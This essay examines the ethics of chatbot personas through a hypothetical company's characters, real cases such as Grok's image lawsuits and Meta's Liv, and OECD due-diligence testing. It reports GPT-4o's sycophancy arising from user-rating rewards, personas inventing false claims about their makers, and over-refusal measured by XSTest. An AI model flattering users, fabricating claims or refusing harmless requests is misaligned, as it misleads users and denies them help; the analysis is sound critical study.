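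Legislatures have good reasons not to outlaw every demeaning stereotype. Such a law would apply to novelists and comedians, and governments would abuse it. Much of what is wrong with a persona will therefore stay legal, and if companies leave it to the law, nobody will address it. Rewriting Dalia also differs from giving the shareholders' money to a charity, because Fernhill would only be declining to earn money by harming other people. Friedman would not have accepted this distinction, since he treated voluntary spending on pollution control as a tax too. So the disagreement is about whether shareholders are entitled to profits from harming outsiders until a statute prohibits the harm. It is hard to believe they are when the harm is serious, but more plausible when it is a mild cliché.

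### Would companies become judges of opinion?

A second worry, which deserves more sympathy, is that if companies must answer for everything a chatbot says on contested subjects, they will have to decide which opinions are acceptable, and a handful of firms will set the limits for an enormous number of people. This could go wrong, as when Musk promised to "fix" an accurate answer about political violence from xAI's chatbot. Voinea and colleagues also point to pressure from governments and local custom. Where the rights of women or sexual minorities are in dispute, a company may build its chatbot to avoid the subject or to treat discrimination as normal. They hold the company responsible for the harm to a gay teenager in such a place, even if it was only complying with local norms. But a vague duty to avoid "harmful" speech could make the teenager's position worse, because the local authorities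 may consider his own views harmful.

However, a provider judges opinions whether or not it has a duty. Fernhill's prompt already shapes Dalia's opinions, and telling her to agree with everyone is also a choice. The duty covers only the company's own product, so users can still say what they like, even to Dalia. The worry is a reason to keep the duty narrow, though. A duty not to demean people for their race, sex or origin would still let Dalia argue for less immigration. Some cases will stay difficult, such as a remark about immigrants and crime that follows an accurate statistic with a slur.

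### A character that a user wrote

So far Fernhill has written its own character. Suppose it now lets customers write their own, and one of them publishes Uncle Ray, a jolly pub landlord who thinks immigrants are parasites. Thousands of people chat with him. Fernhill's app runs the character, and the larger firm's model generates everything he says.

The UN Guiding Principles distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it and being linked to it. A company that contributes must end its own part, use its influence to reduce what remains, and help with the remedy, whereas one that is merely linked need not provide a remedy itself. John Ruggie, who drafted the Principles, explained in 2017 that contributing and being linked lie on a continuum. A company's place on it depends on how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known, and how good its countermeasures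 were. A company that is only linked to a harm can therefore move towards contributing to it just by ignoring complaints.

| Party | Its part in Uncle Ray | Where it stands | What would make its position worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | Wrote and published the character | Chief author of the prejudice. The Principles address companies, but ordinary morality blames him | Promoting Ray to people likely to act on his views |
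| Fernhill | Hosts Ray, sends his description to the model and delivers his replies | Probably contributing | Recommending Ray on its front page, or leaving him up after complaints |
| Model developer | Trained the model that composes Ray's replies | Linked | Knowing that the model readily elaborates on racist characters and offering providers no way to prevent it |

Fernhill does more than a website that hosts a racist essay, which makes it harder for Fernhill to say that it is only linked. The website displays words that the essayist wrote, whereas Ray's author wrote one paragraph and Fernhill's service has been producing new insults ever since, in conversations the author will never see. The case also doesn't fit neatly into Bryson's distinction. By her test, Fernhill now sells a kit for making bots, so the customer should take more of the blame than Tay's users did. But unlike Photoshop,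 which stops when the user stops, this kit keeps working and supplies most of the material itself.

The customer may have meant Ray as satire, in which case there might be little harm to assign responsibility for. The developer also has more influence over Fernhill than Fernhill has over it. The developer can write conditions into Fernhill's contract and end its access, while Fernhill, as a small customer, can do little except complain or leave.

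### xAI against a user, and an MP against xAI

xAI both trained Grok and offers it to the public, so users are the only people left with whom it could share the blame. It has been trying to do so in court since people began using Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people. These disputes are about images rather than a persona's opinions, but they turn on the same question. As Stanciuc (2026), in *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers for what Grok*, makes, puts it, someone types a request and Grok returns a picture, so who made it?

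On 14 July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man in a federal court in Texas, alleging that he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children and tried to have Grok make explicit images from them (Brittain, *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, 2026). Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI accuses him of "a calculated scheme to weaponize" its tool, and wants damages and a permanent ban. It also wants him to cover what his victims' lawsuits cost the company, under a clause in its terms of service, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). In August xAI brought a similar suit against an Arkansas photographer (gen-ai.news, *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok*, 2026).

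If the allegations are true, these men are guilty of something dreadful and xAI is right to pursue them, but that doesn't settle whether xAI is excused. Its complaint says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material, leading to at least 244 arrests. This is real enforcement, but it also means that xAI knew, on a very large scale, what people were trying to do with Grok. A company shouldn't look guiltier merely because it kept count, so it should be judged by what it could have known and what it then did.

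On that test xAI's record is mixed at best. Techdirt reports that Musk publicly asked Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini and called the result "perfect". One woman suing xAI alleges that her stepfather chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. xAI announced new limits in mid-January, but in early February Reuters found Grok still producing sexualised pictures of people, even when told that the people shown had not consented.

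Jess Asato, a Labour MP who had publicly criticised Grok, filed a claim against xAI at the High Court in London on 3 June for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. Users had made images of her in a bikini and a video of men preparing to assault her. Her lawyers allege that Grok sometimes added sexual details nobody had requested, and that its system instructions included "no restrictions" on adult or offensive content and "assume good intent", according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). Asato says X repeatedly rejected complaints about the material and removed it only after a lawyer intervened.

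The company, now called SpaceXSI, denies liability in a defence dated 29 October. According to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), the company says it removed the images that broke its terms, including the video. It argues that the others could not breach Asato's privacy because sensible people would see that they were "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible". It also says it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". Asato answers that the company calls itself a neutral bystander even though it admits to rewriting users' requests with graphic details of its own and publishing the results from an account it controls.

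The point about prompts is true but proves little, because no chatbot company determines what users type. The company's responsibility depends on what its system does next, and if Asato is right about the rewriting, xAI also supplied part of the request. The argument that the images were obviously fictional may or may not succeed against a privacy claim, but it is a poor moral defence, because a demeaning picture can demean someone even when every viewer knows it is false. One of the images showed Asato in a kitchen, pregnant with quintuplets, and viewers could understand its message about a woman in Parliament without believing it was real.

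As of 20 November 2026, the High Court had not decided the claim. Asato wants damages and an order for "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making such images of her, and the company says she is not entitled to the order. Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok's image editor three days later, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). The Texas suit does not seem to have produced a ruling either. xAI could win there and still lose in London, because a user's liability to xAI would not cancel any liability xAI has to the people in the pictures.

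## Is it wrong to give a chatbot a gender, a race or an agreeable temperament?

Fernhill's writers made Dalia young, female, soft-voiced and easy to please. Long afterwards, a customer got her to agree that immigrants are lazy. Even if a filter now stopped her from saying such things, some critics would object to her, because they think a company can do wrong in choosing a character's traits, whatever the character says.

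### Female assistants

The best-known version of this objection appears in *I'd Blush If I Could*, a report that West, Kraut and Chew (2019) wrote for UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. Its title was Siri's reply when a user called it a bitch. Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant, which together ran on more than two billion devices, had all launched with only a female voice. In a wider survey of 70 voice assistants, over two-thirds had only female voices.

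West and colleagues argue that giving assistants female voices harms women in general. An assistant obeys blunt commands at any hour and in any tone. Calvin Lai, a Harvard researcher on unconscious bias, says people's associations depend on how often they encounter those associations, so each command to a female voice would strengthen the link between women and assistance. People would come to see real women as assistants and penalise those who don't behave like assistants.

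The assistants' replies to abuse made the problem worse. In 2017 the news site Quartz tried insults and sexual remarks on all four assistants, which mostly dodged them or played along. Alexa answered "You're a slut" with "Well, thanks for the feedback." Siri told a user to stop only after eight sexual remarks in a row. After that article and a petition with about 17,000 signatures, Apple and Amazon toned down the replies, and by April 2019 Siri answered the insult behind the report's title with "I don't know how to respond to that." West and colleagues thought the new replies were still inadequate, because the assistants almost never told anyone that a remark was inappropriate.

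The prediction that assistants with female voices will lead people to treat real women worse goes beyond the evidence, since experiments on assistants' voices have found small or mixed effects. The complaint about how assistants respond to abuse doesn't depend on that prediction. Somebody at Apple almost certainly wrote Siri's reply "I'd blush if I could", which portrays a woman who is flattered by an insult. The line is objectionable in the way a nasty joke is, even if nobody who hears it treats women any worse.

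The companies said in their defence that customers prefer female voices. Amazon told Business Insider that its research had found women's voices more sympathetic and pleasant. If so, a company that switches to a man's voice makes its product slightly worse for most people, and few of them will notice the point it is trying to make.

But the studies that West and colleagues review had conflicting results. Some found that most people prefer low-pitched male speech, others that people prefer the voice of the opposite sex, and others that people like a man's voice for authoritative statements and a woman's for help. Businesses seem to have acted on the last finding. Brokerages in Japan used female voices to give stock quotes and male ones to confirm trades. In the late 1990s BMW recalled a car in Germany because so many drivers complained about taking directions from a woman. So people may prefer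 women specifically in helping jobs, but an employer who hired only female receptionists for that reason would get little sympathy. The comparison is imperfect, because no man loses a job when Siri sounds female, but a company still can't justify a stereotype just by showing that customers share it.

One helpful female character is no more demeaning than one female nurse in a novel. The objection is to the pattern, which the makers of the four big assistants set because their products handled over 90% of spoken exchanges with machines in many countries. Dalia adds almost nothing to it. But the report by West and colleagues also predicted that assistants would become companions and portray women as endlessly patient, with no emotional needs of their own. That describes Dalia rather well, and it would be a fair complaint about her even if every other chatbot were male.

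West and colleagues also blame mostly male engineering teams, and think that teams with more women would probably not have made most assistants female by default. They cite Kai, a banking chatbot created mostly by women, which has no gender and tells abusive users to stop. However, Scatter Lab said that mostly women had developed Lee Luda, the student persona that users began sexualising within a week.

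The report called on companies to stop making assistants female by default and to explore "genderless" voices, according to MIT Technology Review. Some of this has happened. In 2021 Apple stopped making Siri female by default in English and began asking new users to choose a voice, and Amazon gave Alexa a male option. ChatGPT has no stated gender, and its users pick a voice from a list. In 2019 a company could fix a coy answer by rewriting one line, but a language model composes each answer afresh, so the company has to use training or the system prompt to make it reply with some self-respect. Strongly gendered characters are now easiest to find among companion chatbots, whose gender is often part of what customers pay for.

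### Liv

Meta launched 28 AI characters on Facebook and Instagram in September 2023, labelled "AI managed by Meta", according to Engadget's *Meta sends its AI-generated profiles to hell where they belong*. One was Liv, whose profile read "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". The technology site 404 Media reported that users ignored the profiles and that those still online had posted nothing since April 2024, although people could still chat with them. After a Meta vice president told the Financial Times in late December 2024 that he expected AI characters to exist on the company's platforms much as ordinary accounts do, people went looking for the existing ones.

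The columnist Karen Attiah described her conversation with Liv in The Washington Post's *I talked to Meta's Black AI character. Here's what she told me* (2025). Liv began by asking her to "spill the tea". It said that its father was African American and its mother White, of Irish and Polish descent. When Attiah asked how it celebrated its African American heritage, Liv mentioned Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and "my mom's fried chicken and collard greens". Liv had described its mother as White, so this answer suggests that the model was listing things associated with the word "Black" rather than describing a consistent family. Attiah called this "digital blackface", a term for the use of Black speech and images by people who aren't Black. Liv had also told another journalist that it grew up in an Italian American home.

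Liv also told Attiah that its creators were ten White men, a White woman and an Asian man, led by a "Dr. Rachel Kim", who regarded White as a neutral identity. News reports repeated parts of this, but there is no good reason to believe it. A language model that has no information about its makers often makes up a plausible answer, and Attiah herself warned readers not to take Liv's statements as fact. There is also no good reason to believe Liv's claim that it guessed users' race from their language and chose a backstory to match. More probably, Meta had never decided who Liv's parents were, so the model made up new ones in each conversation. That would mean Meta wasn't profiling its users, but also that it used Liv's identity to advertise her without having decided what that identity was.

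Meta took the profile down on 3 January 2025, while Attiah was still chatting with it. The company said it was removing the accounts to fix a bug that kept people from blocking them. Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025) reported that users had complained about this problem. The A.V. Club's *Meta says the crappy AI bots going viral this week* reported that Meta also said the accounts came from an early experiment and "were managed by humans". Neither statement addresses the complaint about Liv. If people were managing the account, they had more than a year to notice how it talked about being Black.

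Liv itself suggested that Black creators should rebuild it. In NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'* (2025), Attiah said she didn't know whether hiring more Black creators to get better Black bots was the answer, and that she would prefer humans. She had also complained in her column that companies borrow Black speech to attract users while Black artists go underpaid.

A rule that only Black writers may create Black characters would be too strict. Novelists often write across race, sometimes very well, and the rule would limit a small company with only White writers to White characters. But a novelist chooses every line and puts their name on the book, whereas probably nobody at Meta chose the collard greens. Readers also don't turn to a character in a novel for support as a fellow member of their group. Liv said its goal should be to support queer Black people, and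 Attiah worried about what would happen if someone struggling with their identity grew attached to a bot that then said its own existence did harm.

These differences make it more important to consult the people a character portrays, early enough that they can advise against creating it. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with chatbots that used African American English or queer slang. Speakers of African American English preferred a chatbot that used standard English, and participants from both groups called the imitations "unnatural" and "a mockery". A company that meant the dialect to be welcoming could have learned this by asking. But advisers who approve a prompt can't vouch for the conversations it will produce, and no panel can represent all Black women.

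### Should a Black character behave differently from a White one?

Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, describe two conflicting ideas of fairness: invariance, which holds that a system should behave identically whatever social group is involved, and adaptation, which holds that its behaviour should vary with the group. Studying software that suggests replies to messages, they changed a name, a country or a feature of dialect in a message, recorded how the suggestions changed, and asked people what the software should do. People who favoured adaptation pointed to cultural differences and social norms. Those who favoured invariance worried about false assumptions, or thought that software would adapt badly.

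The software sometimes avoided the problem by suggesting no replies. For most of the world's countries, it offered none when a message named the country. Lucy and colleagues note that such silence can imply that some groups need the service less than others do.

Wang and colleagues apply the two ideas to companions. If Fernhill made a Black companion that behaved exactly like its generic one, it would avoid stereotypes, but only the picture would differ. The generic character isn't neutral, since it would probably speak standard American English and take the majority's customs for granted. The app would then include Black characters but nothing of Black life, which Wang and colleagues call erasure. If Fernhill instead asked for a recognisably Black character, the model would draw the differences from training text full of stereotypes, and the result would tend towards caricature.

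The companion users whom Wang and colleagues interviewed wanted personas with recognisable identities but were wary of stereotypes. One Asian participant said that after a bad day he would want an Asian father to comfort him. Another said that a companion shouldn't be too stereotyped, but that without any stereotype it was hard to tell one persona from another. Wang and colleagues think that small markers such as foods or sports are less likely to be harmful than stereotypes of behaviour, but that they can still become caricatures, as Liv's fried chicken did.

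The conflict is easier to handle if a company decides which traits should vary with a character's race or gender. Temperament shouldn't. Making Asian characters more submissive, as all three models in the same study did, adds no cultural knowledge. Experience can vary, because a Black character may have lived through things that a White one hasn't, but it should be one person's experience. Google's writers imagined Google Assistant as a young woman from Colorado, the youngest daughter of a research librarian and a physics professor, with a history degree and a liking for kayaks. Those details can't be guessed from her gender, unlike Liv's holidays, which were predictable from her race.

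However, adding detail also carries a risk. Some interviewees wanted companions of other races to learn how people of those races see things, and a detailed invented childhood would mislead them more than a crude one. Wang and colleagues propose that apps tell users that a racial persona doesn't represent a community and label stories about its upbringing as fiction. This seems a small burden for Fernhill.

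### A character built to please

Dalia's agreeable temperament contributed more to her remark about immigrants than any of her other traits. It seems more harmless than a gender or a race because it doesn't portray a group.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began to withdraw the update on Monday.

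OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause. In one stage of training, the model writes replies, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

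OpenAI mentioned anger and doubts but not prejudice. It is easy to see how the same thing could happen with prejudice, though, and some invented numbers may help. Suppose a user says that immigrants are lazy. The main signal gives 0.8 to a reply that politely disagrees and 0.5 to one that agrees. The user would give them 0.3 and 0.9. If the total score is the main score plus the user's score multiplied by a weight *w*, disagreement wins only when

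0.8 + 0.3*w* > 0.5 + 0.9*w*

which means when *w* is below 0.5. Above that, training rewards agreement, although the main signal still favours the better answer and nobody at the company wanted a prejudiced chatbot.

A model may learn to agree with prejudiced users without many ratings from them. It can learn from millions of harmless conversations that people like agreement, and then agree with a bigot about immigrants as readily as with someone who is proud of a poem. Immigrants have no say in those ratings, because only the person in the conversation can rate the replies.

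OpenAI could have caught the problem before the release. Some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI went with the users, which it later called "the wrong call". Users' approval had helped to cause the fault, and OpenAI then took that approval as evidence that the model was fine. In its second statement on the problem, OpenAI promised that personality problems could block future launches even when the numbers look good. Willison (2025), who had found the first statement "relatively thin", compared the second to a good engineering report on an outage.

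A chatbot can still be warm. A lonely person may want company rather than a debate, and a companion that corrected every careless remark would be unbearable. Several of the interviewees said they valued kindness or emotional understanding in a chatbot, but one of them also hoped that a companion wouldn't simply go along with a racist user. A good friend can be kind and still say that she sees things differently, or change the subject. By asking for someone "easy to please", Fernhill's writers confused being kind with having no opinions of one's own. A character without opinions is a poor friend to anybody, and when she is also a young woman for hire, she is close to what West and colleagues were complaining about.

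### When does a lifelike character deceive?

The clearest cases of deception involve people who don't know they are dealing with a machine. In May 2018 Google played recordings of its Duplex system phoning a restaurant and a hair salon to make bookings. Its speech was full of "mm-hmm" and "ah", and the staff who answered took it for a human. After criticism, Google adopted a policy of telling people that the caller was an AI. The head of Google Assistant's personality team then said that an assistant should speak like a person but never pretend to be one. West and colleagues think this is contradictory, arguing that anything that speaks like a person inevitably pretends to be one.

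A company can give its chatbot a fictional job without deceiving users, provided it makes clear that they are talking to a chatbot. If Fernhill does this, users will understand that Dalia's job in a café is invented, just as a theatre audience understands that the actor playing Hamlet is not a Danish prince.

Labelling a character as AI doesn't stop it from misleading users in other ways, however. Another of Meta's labelled characters, a retired textile businessman called Grandpa Brian, said that Meta had based him on interviews with 100 retirees through a New York nonprofit called "Seniors Share Wisdom". All of this was invented, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Purges AI-Generated Facebook and Instagram Accounts Amid Backlash* (2025), and under questioning Brian admitted that "I took a shortcut with the truth". A user could know that Brian was software and still believe that Meta had consulted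 old people about him. Liv's account of its creators misled in the same way. Both characters made false claims about a real company, and those claims could lead someone to trust them. Likewise, if Dalia told a customer that Fernhill had interviewed a hundred café workers, she would be making a claim about the company that wasn't part of her fictional persona.

A companion chatbot's claims about its feelings are harder to classify. If it says it missed the user and he knows it didn't, he has no false belief, so calling this deception seems wrong. It may still be manipulation if Fernhill uses the line to stop him from closing the app.

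Human likeness also has drawbacks for the provider. Research surveyed by Chaves and Gerosa found that overly human chatbots can feel uncanny and that they raise expectations the software then fails to meet.

### What could a provider do instead?

Fernhill could leave out Dalia's gender and race, offer a cast of characters, let each customer choose, or replace her with something plainly artificial.

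| Option | What it solves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| No stated gender or race | Fernhill portrays no group, so it can't caricature one | Minorities vanish from the app, and the majority's manners become the default |
| Several personas | No group is tied to a single role, such as helper | More characters to write and test, any of which may be a caricature |
| The user chooses | No default, and people can have a companion like themselves | Customers can order a demeaning character, and the people it demeans have no say |
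| A plainly artificial character | Nobody mistakes it for a person, and it has little to stereotype | Less comfort for people who want someone who shares their background |

Most of Wang and colleagues' interviewees preferred a raceless companion, which counts in favour of the first option. A voice can also be neutral. In 2019 campaigners released Q, a synthetic voice between 145 and 175 hertz, a range that listeners often can't place as male or female. They had tested it on more than 4,000 people. A neutral voice is more useful to a bank than to Fernhill, whose customers are looking for somebody in particular.

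Offering several personas avoids stereotypes only if companies also rethink how they write each one. Companies have given male assistants different scripts from female ones, with more definite quantities and fewer personal pronouns, and focus groups found a male voice reading a script written for a female one unsettling and untrustworthy. When Samsung launched its assistant Bixby, it tagged the female voice "chipper" and "cheerful" and the male one "assertive" and "confident", so including a male voice added another stereotype.

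Letting users choose a chatbot's persona is the most attractive option because it respects what they want and spares the company from choosing for them, though the company still decides which personas to offer. The navigation app Waze offered hundreds of voices, but critics pointed out that far fewer were female than male. West and colleagues add that personalisation can hide bias, since other users can't easily reproduce the answer one person received. Fernhill should probably let customers choose a character's sex, age and background, but decide for itself how servile the character is.

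Artificial characters have done better than one might expect. The Chinese company Alibaba gave its assistant a cartoonish voice that is not clearly male or female, and some of its speakers have a screen with cat's eyes. Kip, an office assistant, was a penguin because people tend not to assume a penguin's sex. Poncho, a cat that delivered weather forecasts until 2018, was made male, but it answered profanity with "Uh... rude" and took a break if the user wouldn't apologise.

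But changing a persona's species doesn't change its temperament. If Fernhill turned Dalia into a penguin and left "easy to please" in the prompt, the chatbot could still agree with a user who says immigrants are lazy.

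## What should a provider do before and after releasing a persona?

Microsoft, Scatter Lab and xAI all promised better procedures after a persona had embarrassed them. Governments have since agreed on voluntary guidance about what companies should do beforehand. The OECD published this *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Abelson and Bijelic (2026) write in *The OECD’s new responsible AI guidance* that every OECD member country, 17 partner governments and the EU back it.

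The OECD sets out six steps:

1. Write responsible conduct into the company's policies and management.
2. Identify and assess the harm its business causes or might cause.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce that harm.
4. Track whether the measures work.
5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Provide a remedy, or cooperate in one, where appropriate.

Companies should work on all six steps at once and keep repeating them, because an update may make a chatbot fail tests it used to pass. The OECD calls due diligence "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement", and it expects less formal systems from small firms than from large ones.

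### A student companion

Suppose Fernhill plans a second character of its own, called Wren. Wren will help university students revise and keep them company late at night. It will have no stated gender or race and will run on the same rented model. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| Step | What Fernhill decides | What it tests | What it records | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
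| 1. Policy | Wren is for adults, and two people must approve any change to its prompt | Whether one employee can get round that rule | Every version of the prompt, and who approved it | The policy and the name of the director responsible |
| 2. Identify | Which harms to deal with first | 4,000 replies about ten groups | Each prompt, reply and grade | The main risks and how Fernhill ranked them |
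| 3. Prevent | Which safeguards to use | The same prompts again, plus harmless messages | What each change improved or made worse | The safeguards, with dates |
| 4. Track | What failure rate will stop the service | A daily sample of conversations | Failures by group and by version | Failure rates, twice a year |
| 5. Communicate | What to keep confidential | Whether students understand the notices | Questions from outside and the answers | Wren's limits, and any serious incidents |
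| 6. Remedy | Who may complain | How long a trial complaint takes | Complaints and their outcomes | How to complain, and what has changed as a result |

Fernhill limits Wren to adults because the OECD lists companionship among the high-risk uses of AI, "particularly involving minors or other vulnerable individuals". OpenAI also has separate rules for young users, and in August 2026 it clarified how its models should handle relationships with teenagers (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). An age limit won't keep out every 17-year-old, so Fernhill should write Wren as if some had got in. Fernhill also requires two approvals because xAI twice blamed lone employees for changes to Grok's prompt.

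The OECD ranks harms by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and how hard it is to undo. On this scale, Fernhill should first deal with the risk that Wren encourages a student to harm himself, which is unlikely but irreversible. A prejudiced remark is usually less grave, but it is more likely and can reach far more people. The OECD expects companies to show that they are monitoring both kinds of risk, so Fernhill can't ignore prejudice just because self-harm is worse.

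### Testing Wren

Before writing any tests, Fernhill should talk to the people Wren might insult. The OECD recommends consulting such people before and during a project, and suggests letting some of them take part in the tests. A society for foreign students, for example, would probably know insults that nobody at Fernhill has heard.

With their help, Fernhill writes 80 prompts about each of ten groups. Nine are groups that people often insult, such as immigrants and lesbians. The tenth is the local majority, which Fernhill needs as a comparison to tell whether Wren treats a minority worse. Half of the prompts are plain questions, like the one that drew a slur from Lee Luda. The other half are prejudiced remarks that invite Wren to agree. A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so Fernhill runs each one five times, which gives 10 × 80 × 5 = 4,000 replies.

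Two reviewers grade every reply separately, and Fernhill checks how often they disagree. The OECD wants companies to test their measuring tools as well as their products, because crude scoring like that in Sheng and colleagues' study can mislead.

| Prompts | Replies | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, all ten groups | 2,000 | 1 | 0.05% |
| Prejudiced remarks about immigrants | 200 | 9 | 4.5% |
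| Prejudiced remarks about the other nine groups | 1,800 | 2 | 0.11% |
| All | 4,000 | 12 | 0.3% |

Suppose Wren grows to a million conversations a day. Multiplying a million by 0.3% gives 3,000 failures, but this is far too high, because most students will be talking about exams or breakups. If 2% of conversations touch on one of the ten groups, and each of those is about as risky as one test prompt, the estimate is

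1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.003 = 60 failures a day

or about 22,000 a year. Fernhill could reasonably decide that this is too many, even though 99.7% of the replies passed.

The average also hides the fact that nine of the twelve failures came from remarks about immigrants. If Wren has an independent 4.5% chance of agreeing with each such remark, a student who makes 20 of them has about a 60% chance of getting it to agree at least once (1 − 0.955²⁰ ≈ 0.60). Fernhill should therefore publish its results for each group, because an overall rate would make Wren look better than it is for the people it insults most.

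### Safeguards and how they fail

Most of Wren's failures come from agreeing with people, so Fernhill checks Wren's prompt and finds that the writers copied "easy to please" from Dalia's prompt. They replace the phrase with an instruction to be kind but to say so when it disagrees. In the next test, none of the 4,000 replies fails.

The true failure rate may still not be zero. If it is *p*, the chance of 4,000 clean replies in a row is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 3/4,000, or 0.075%. At a million conversations a day, that rate would allow 15 failures. The real upper limit on *p* is somewhat higher, because five runs of one prompt are less informative than five different prompts. Fernhill should also add new prompts, since its writers have seen the old ones.

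Instructions are quick and easy to change, but their effect can weaken as a conversation goes on, so Fernhill needs to test long conversations as well as single replies. Instructions can also conflict with each other, as xAI concluded after Grok praised Hitler.

**Cleaning the training data** addresses the problem earlier, but only the model developer can do it. Fernhill can ask the developer what it removed and how it tested for stereotypes. The OECD calls a firm in this position a "control point", because a few such firms supply many others. It suggests that customers check whether these firms practise due diligence, which saves each customer from investigating everything further up the supply chain. If the developer won't answer, Fernhill can look for academic tests of the model or, as a last resort, rent a different model. Even a diligent developer will miss things. For example, a program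 that deletes every page containing a slur will keep a politely worded essay on racial inferiority. It will also delete a victim's account of being called the slur.

**Output filters** check each reply before the user sees it. If a student writes that immigrants are lazy and Wren answers "Honestly, yes", the reply contains no offensive word, so the filter has to read the student's message too. When prejudiced replies are rare, even a good filter can block more harmless replies than prejudiced ones. Suppose it catches 90% of prejudiced replies and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. On a day with 15 prejudiced replies among 20,000, it would stop 13 or 14 of them and about 200 harmless replies.

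### When a filter silences the people it protects

Many of those 200 harmless replies would probably be to members of the groups, who have the most reason to mention those groups. A lesbian student who asks how to come out to her parents uses a word that a crude filter would flag. If Fernhill blocked every mention of lesbians, Wren would never insult them, but it would also refuse to talk to them about their lives.

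*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) shows how filters acquire this fault. The researchers studied software trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to spot abuse. The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the abusive comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, because people often use it as an insult. The software learned to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse and gave high scores to harmless sentences in which people said they were gay. The researchers reduced the problem by adding harmless text that contained such words to the training data, and the software remained about as accurate overall.

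Cleaning training data can have the same effect. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a huge collection of web pages used to train language models. Its makers had dropped every page that contained a word on a list of obscenities and similar terms. The filter removed about 42% of the pages that software classified as African American English, compared with about 6% of those classified as White American English. It was also unusually likely to remove pages that mentioned being gay or lesbian. A model trained on the remaining pages learns less about these people from their own writing and may rely more on what others say about them.

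Chatbots can also refuse too much without any filter. XSTest, a test by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, includes 250 harmless prompts that look like dangerous ones. Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, refused 38% of them outright. All these systems are old, and newer ones that take more account of context probably do better. But the people a filter silences may leave without complaining, so Fernhill might not learn that something was wrong.

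Fernhill should therefore add a few hundred harmless messages to its test, many of them written by members of the ten groups, and count how often Wren refuses or changes the subject. It should publish this rate beside the failure rate, because a company can easily improve one by making the other worse. It can also reduce the harm from the filter's mistakes. The OECD describes filters that return a blank response, but Fernhill could have Wren write a second draft instead. A student whose message set off the filter by mistake would then get a slightly blander answer instead of none.

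### After release

**Staged release** means opening a service to a few people first. Fernhill lets in 1,000 students, who have 2,000 conversations a day, about 40 of them touching on one of the groups. At a failure rate of 0.075%, two weeks of this would produce 0.4 failures on average. Fernhill would probably see no failures in the trial, even if Wren would fail 15 times a day after the full release. Volunteers may also behave better than the forum users who targeted Luda. A staged release is still worthwhile because it can reveal common faults that nobody thought to test for. To find rare ones, Fernhill also needs "red teaming", in which people deliberately try to make Wren misbehave.

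**Human monitoring** is hard for the same reason. If reviewers read 200 conversations a day, chosen at random from a million, they would find one of those 15 daily failures about once a year. If software first selected the 20,000 conversations that touch on the groups, the same reviewers would find about one a week. Students tell a companion private things, so Fernhill should warn them that staff may read their conversations, and it should remove names before anyone does.

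**A stop switch** is only useful if someone is prepared to press it. The OECD recommends deciding before release what will trigger a correction, who will respond and which decisions will be automatic. Fernhill might suspend Wren whenever reviewers find three failures in one day's sample. If Wren failed 15 times a day in total, the sample would include three by chance about once in five years. If a bad update raised the failure rate to 3%, the sample would include about six failures. But even a daily sample is slow, since xAI's bad update did its damage in 16 hours, so whoever is on duty should also be able to stop Wren after seeing a single flagrant reply.

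Suspending Wren would be hard on students who rely on it, as some users relied on Luda. Fernhill could make this easier on them by going back to the last good version instead of shutting Wren down. Restarting also needs care, as Microsoft found when it accidentally released Tay again. The OECD wants "a high bar" for bringing back a system that has caused harm, with extensive tests and ideally some outside involvement.

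### Publishing and remedying

The OECD recommends that companies publish the main risks they have found, how they ranked them, what they did about them, and how they will know whether it worked, with allowances for commercial secrets and security. Fernhill has reason to keep some test prompts private, because people could use the successful ones to attack Wren, and a developer could train its model to pass them without making it less prejudiced. But this doesn't justify hiding the results, and Fernhill can still publish the number of prompts, the rules for grading them, a few examples and the failures for each group.

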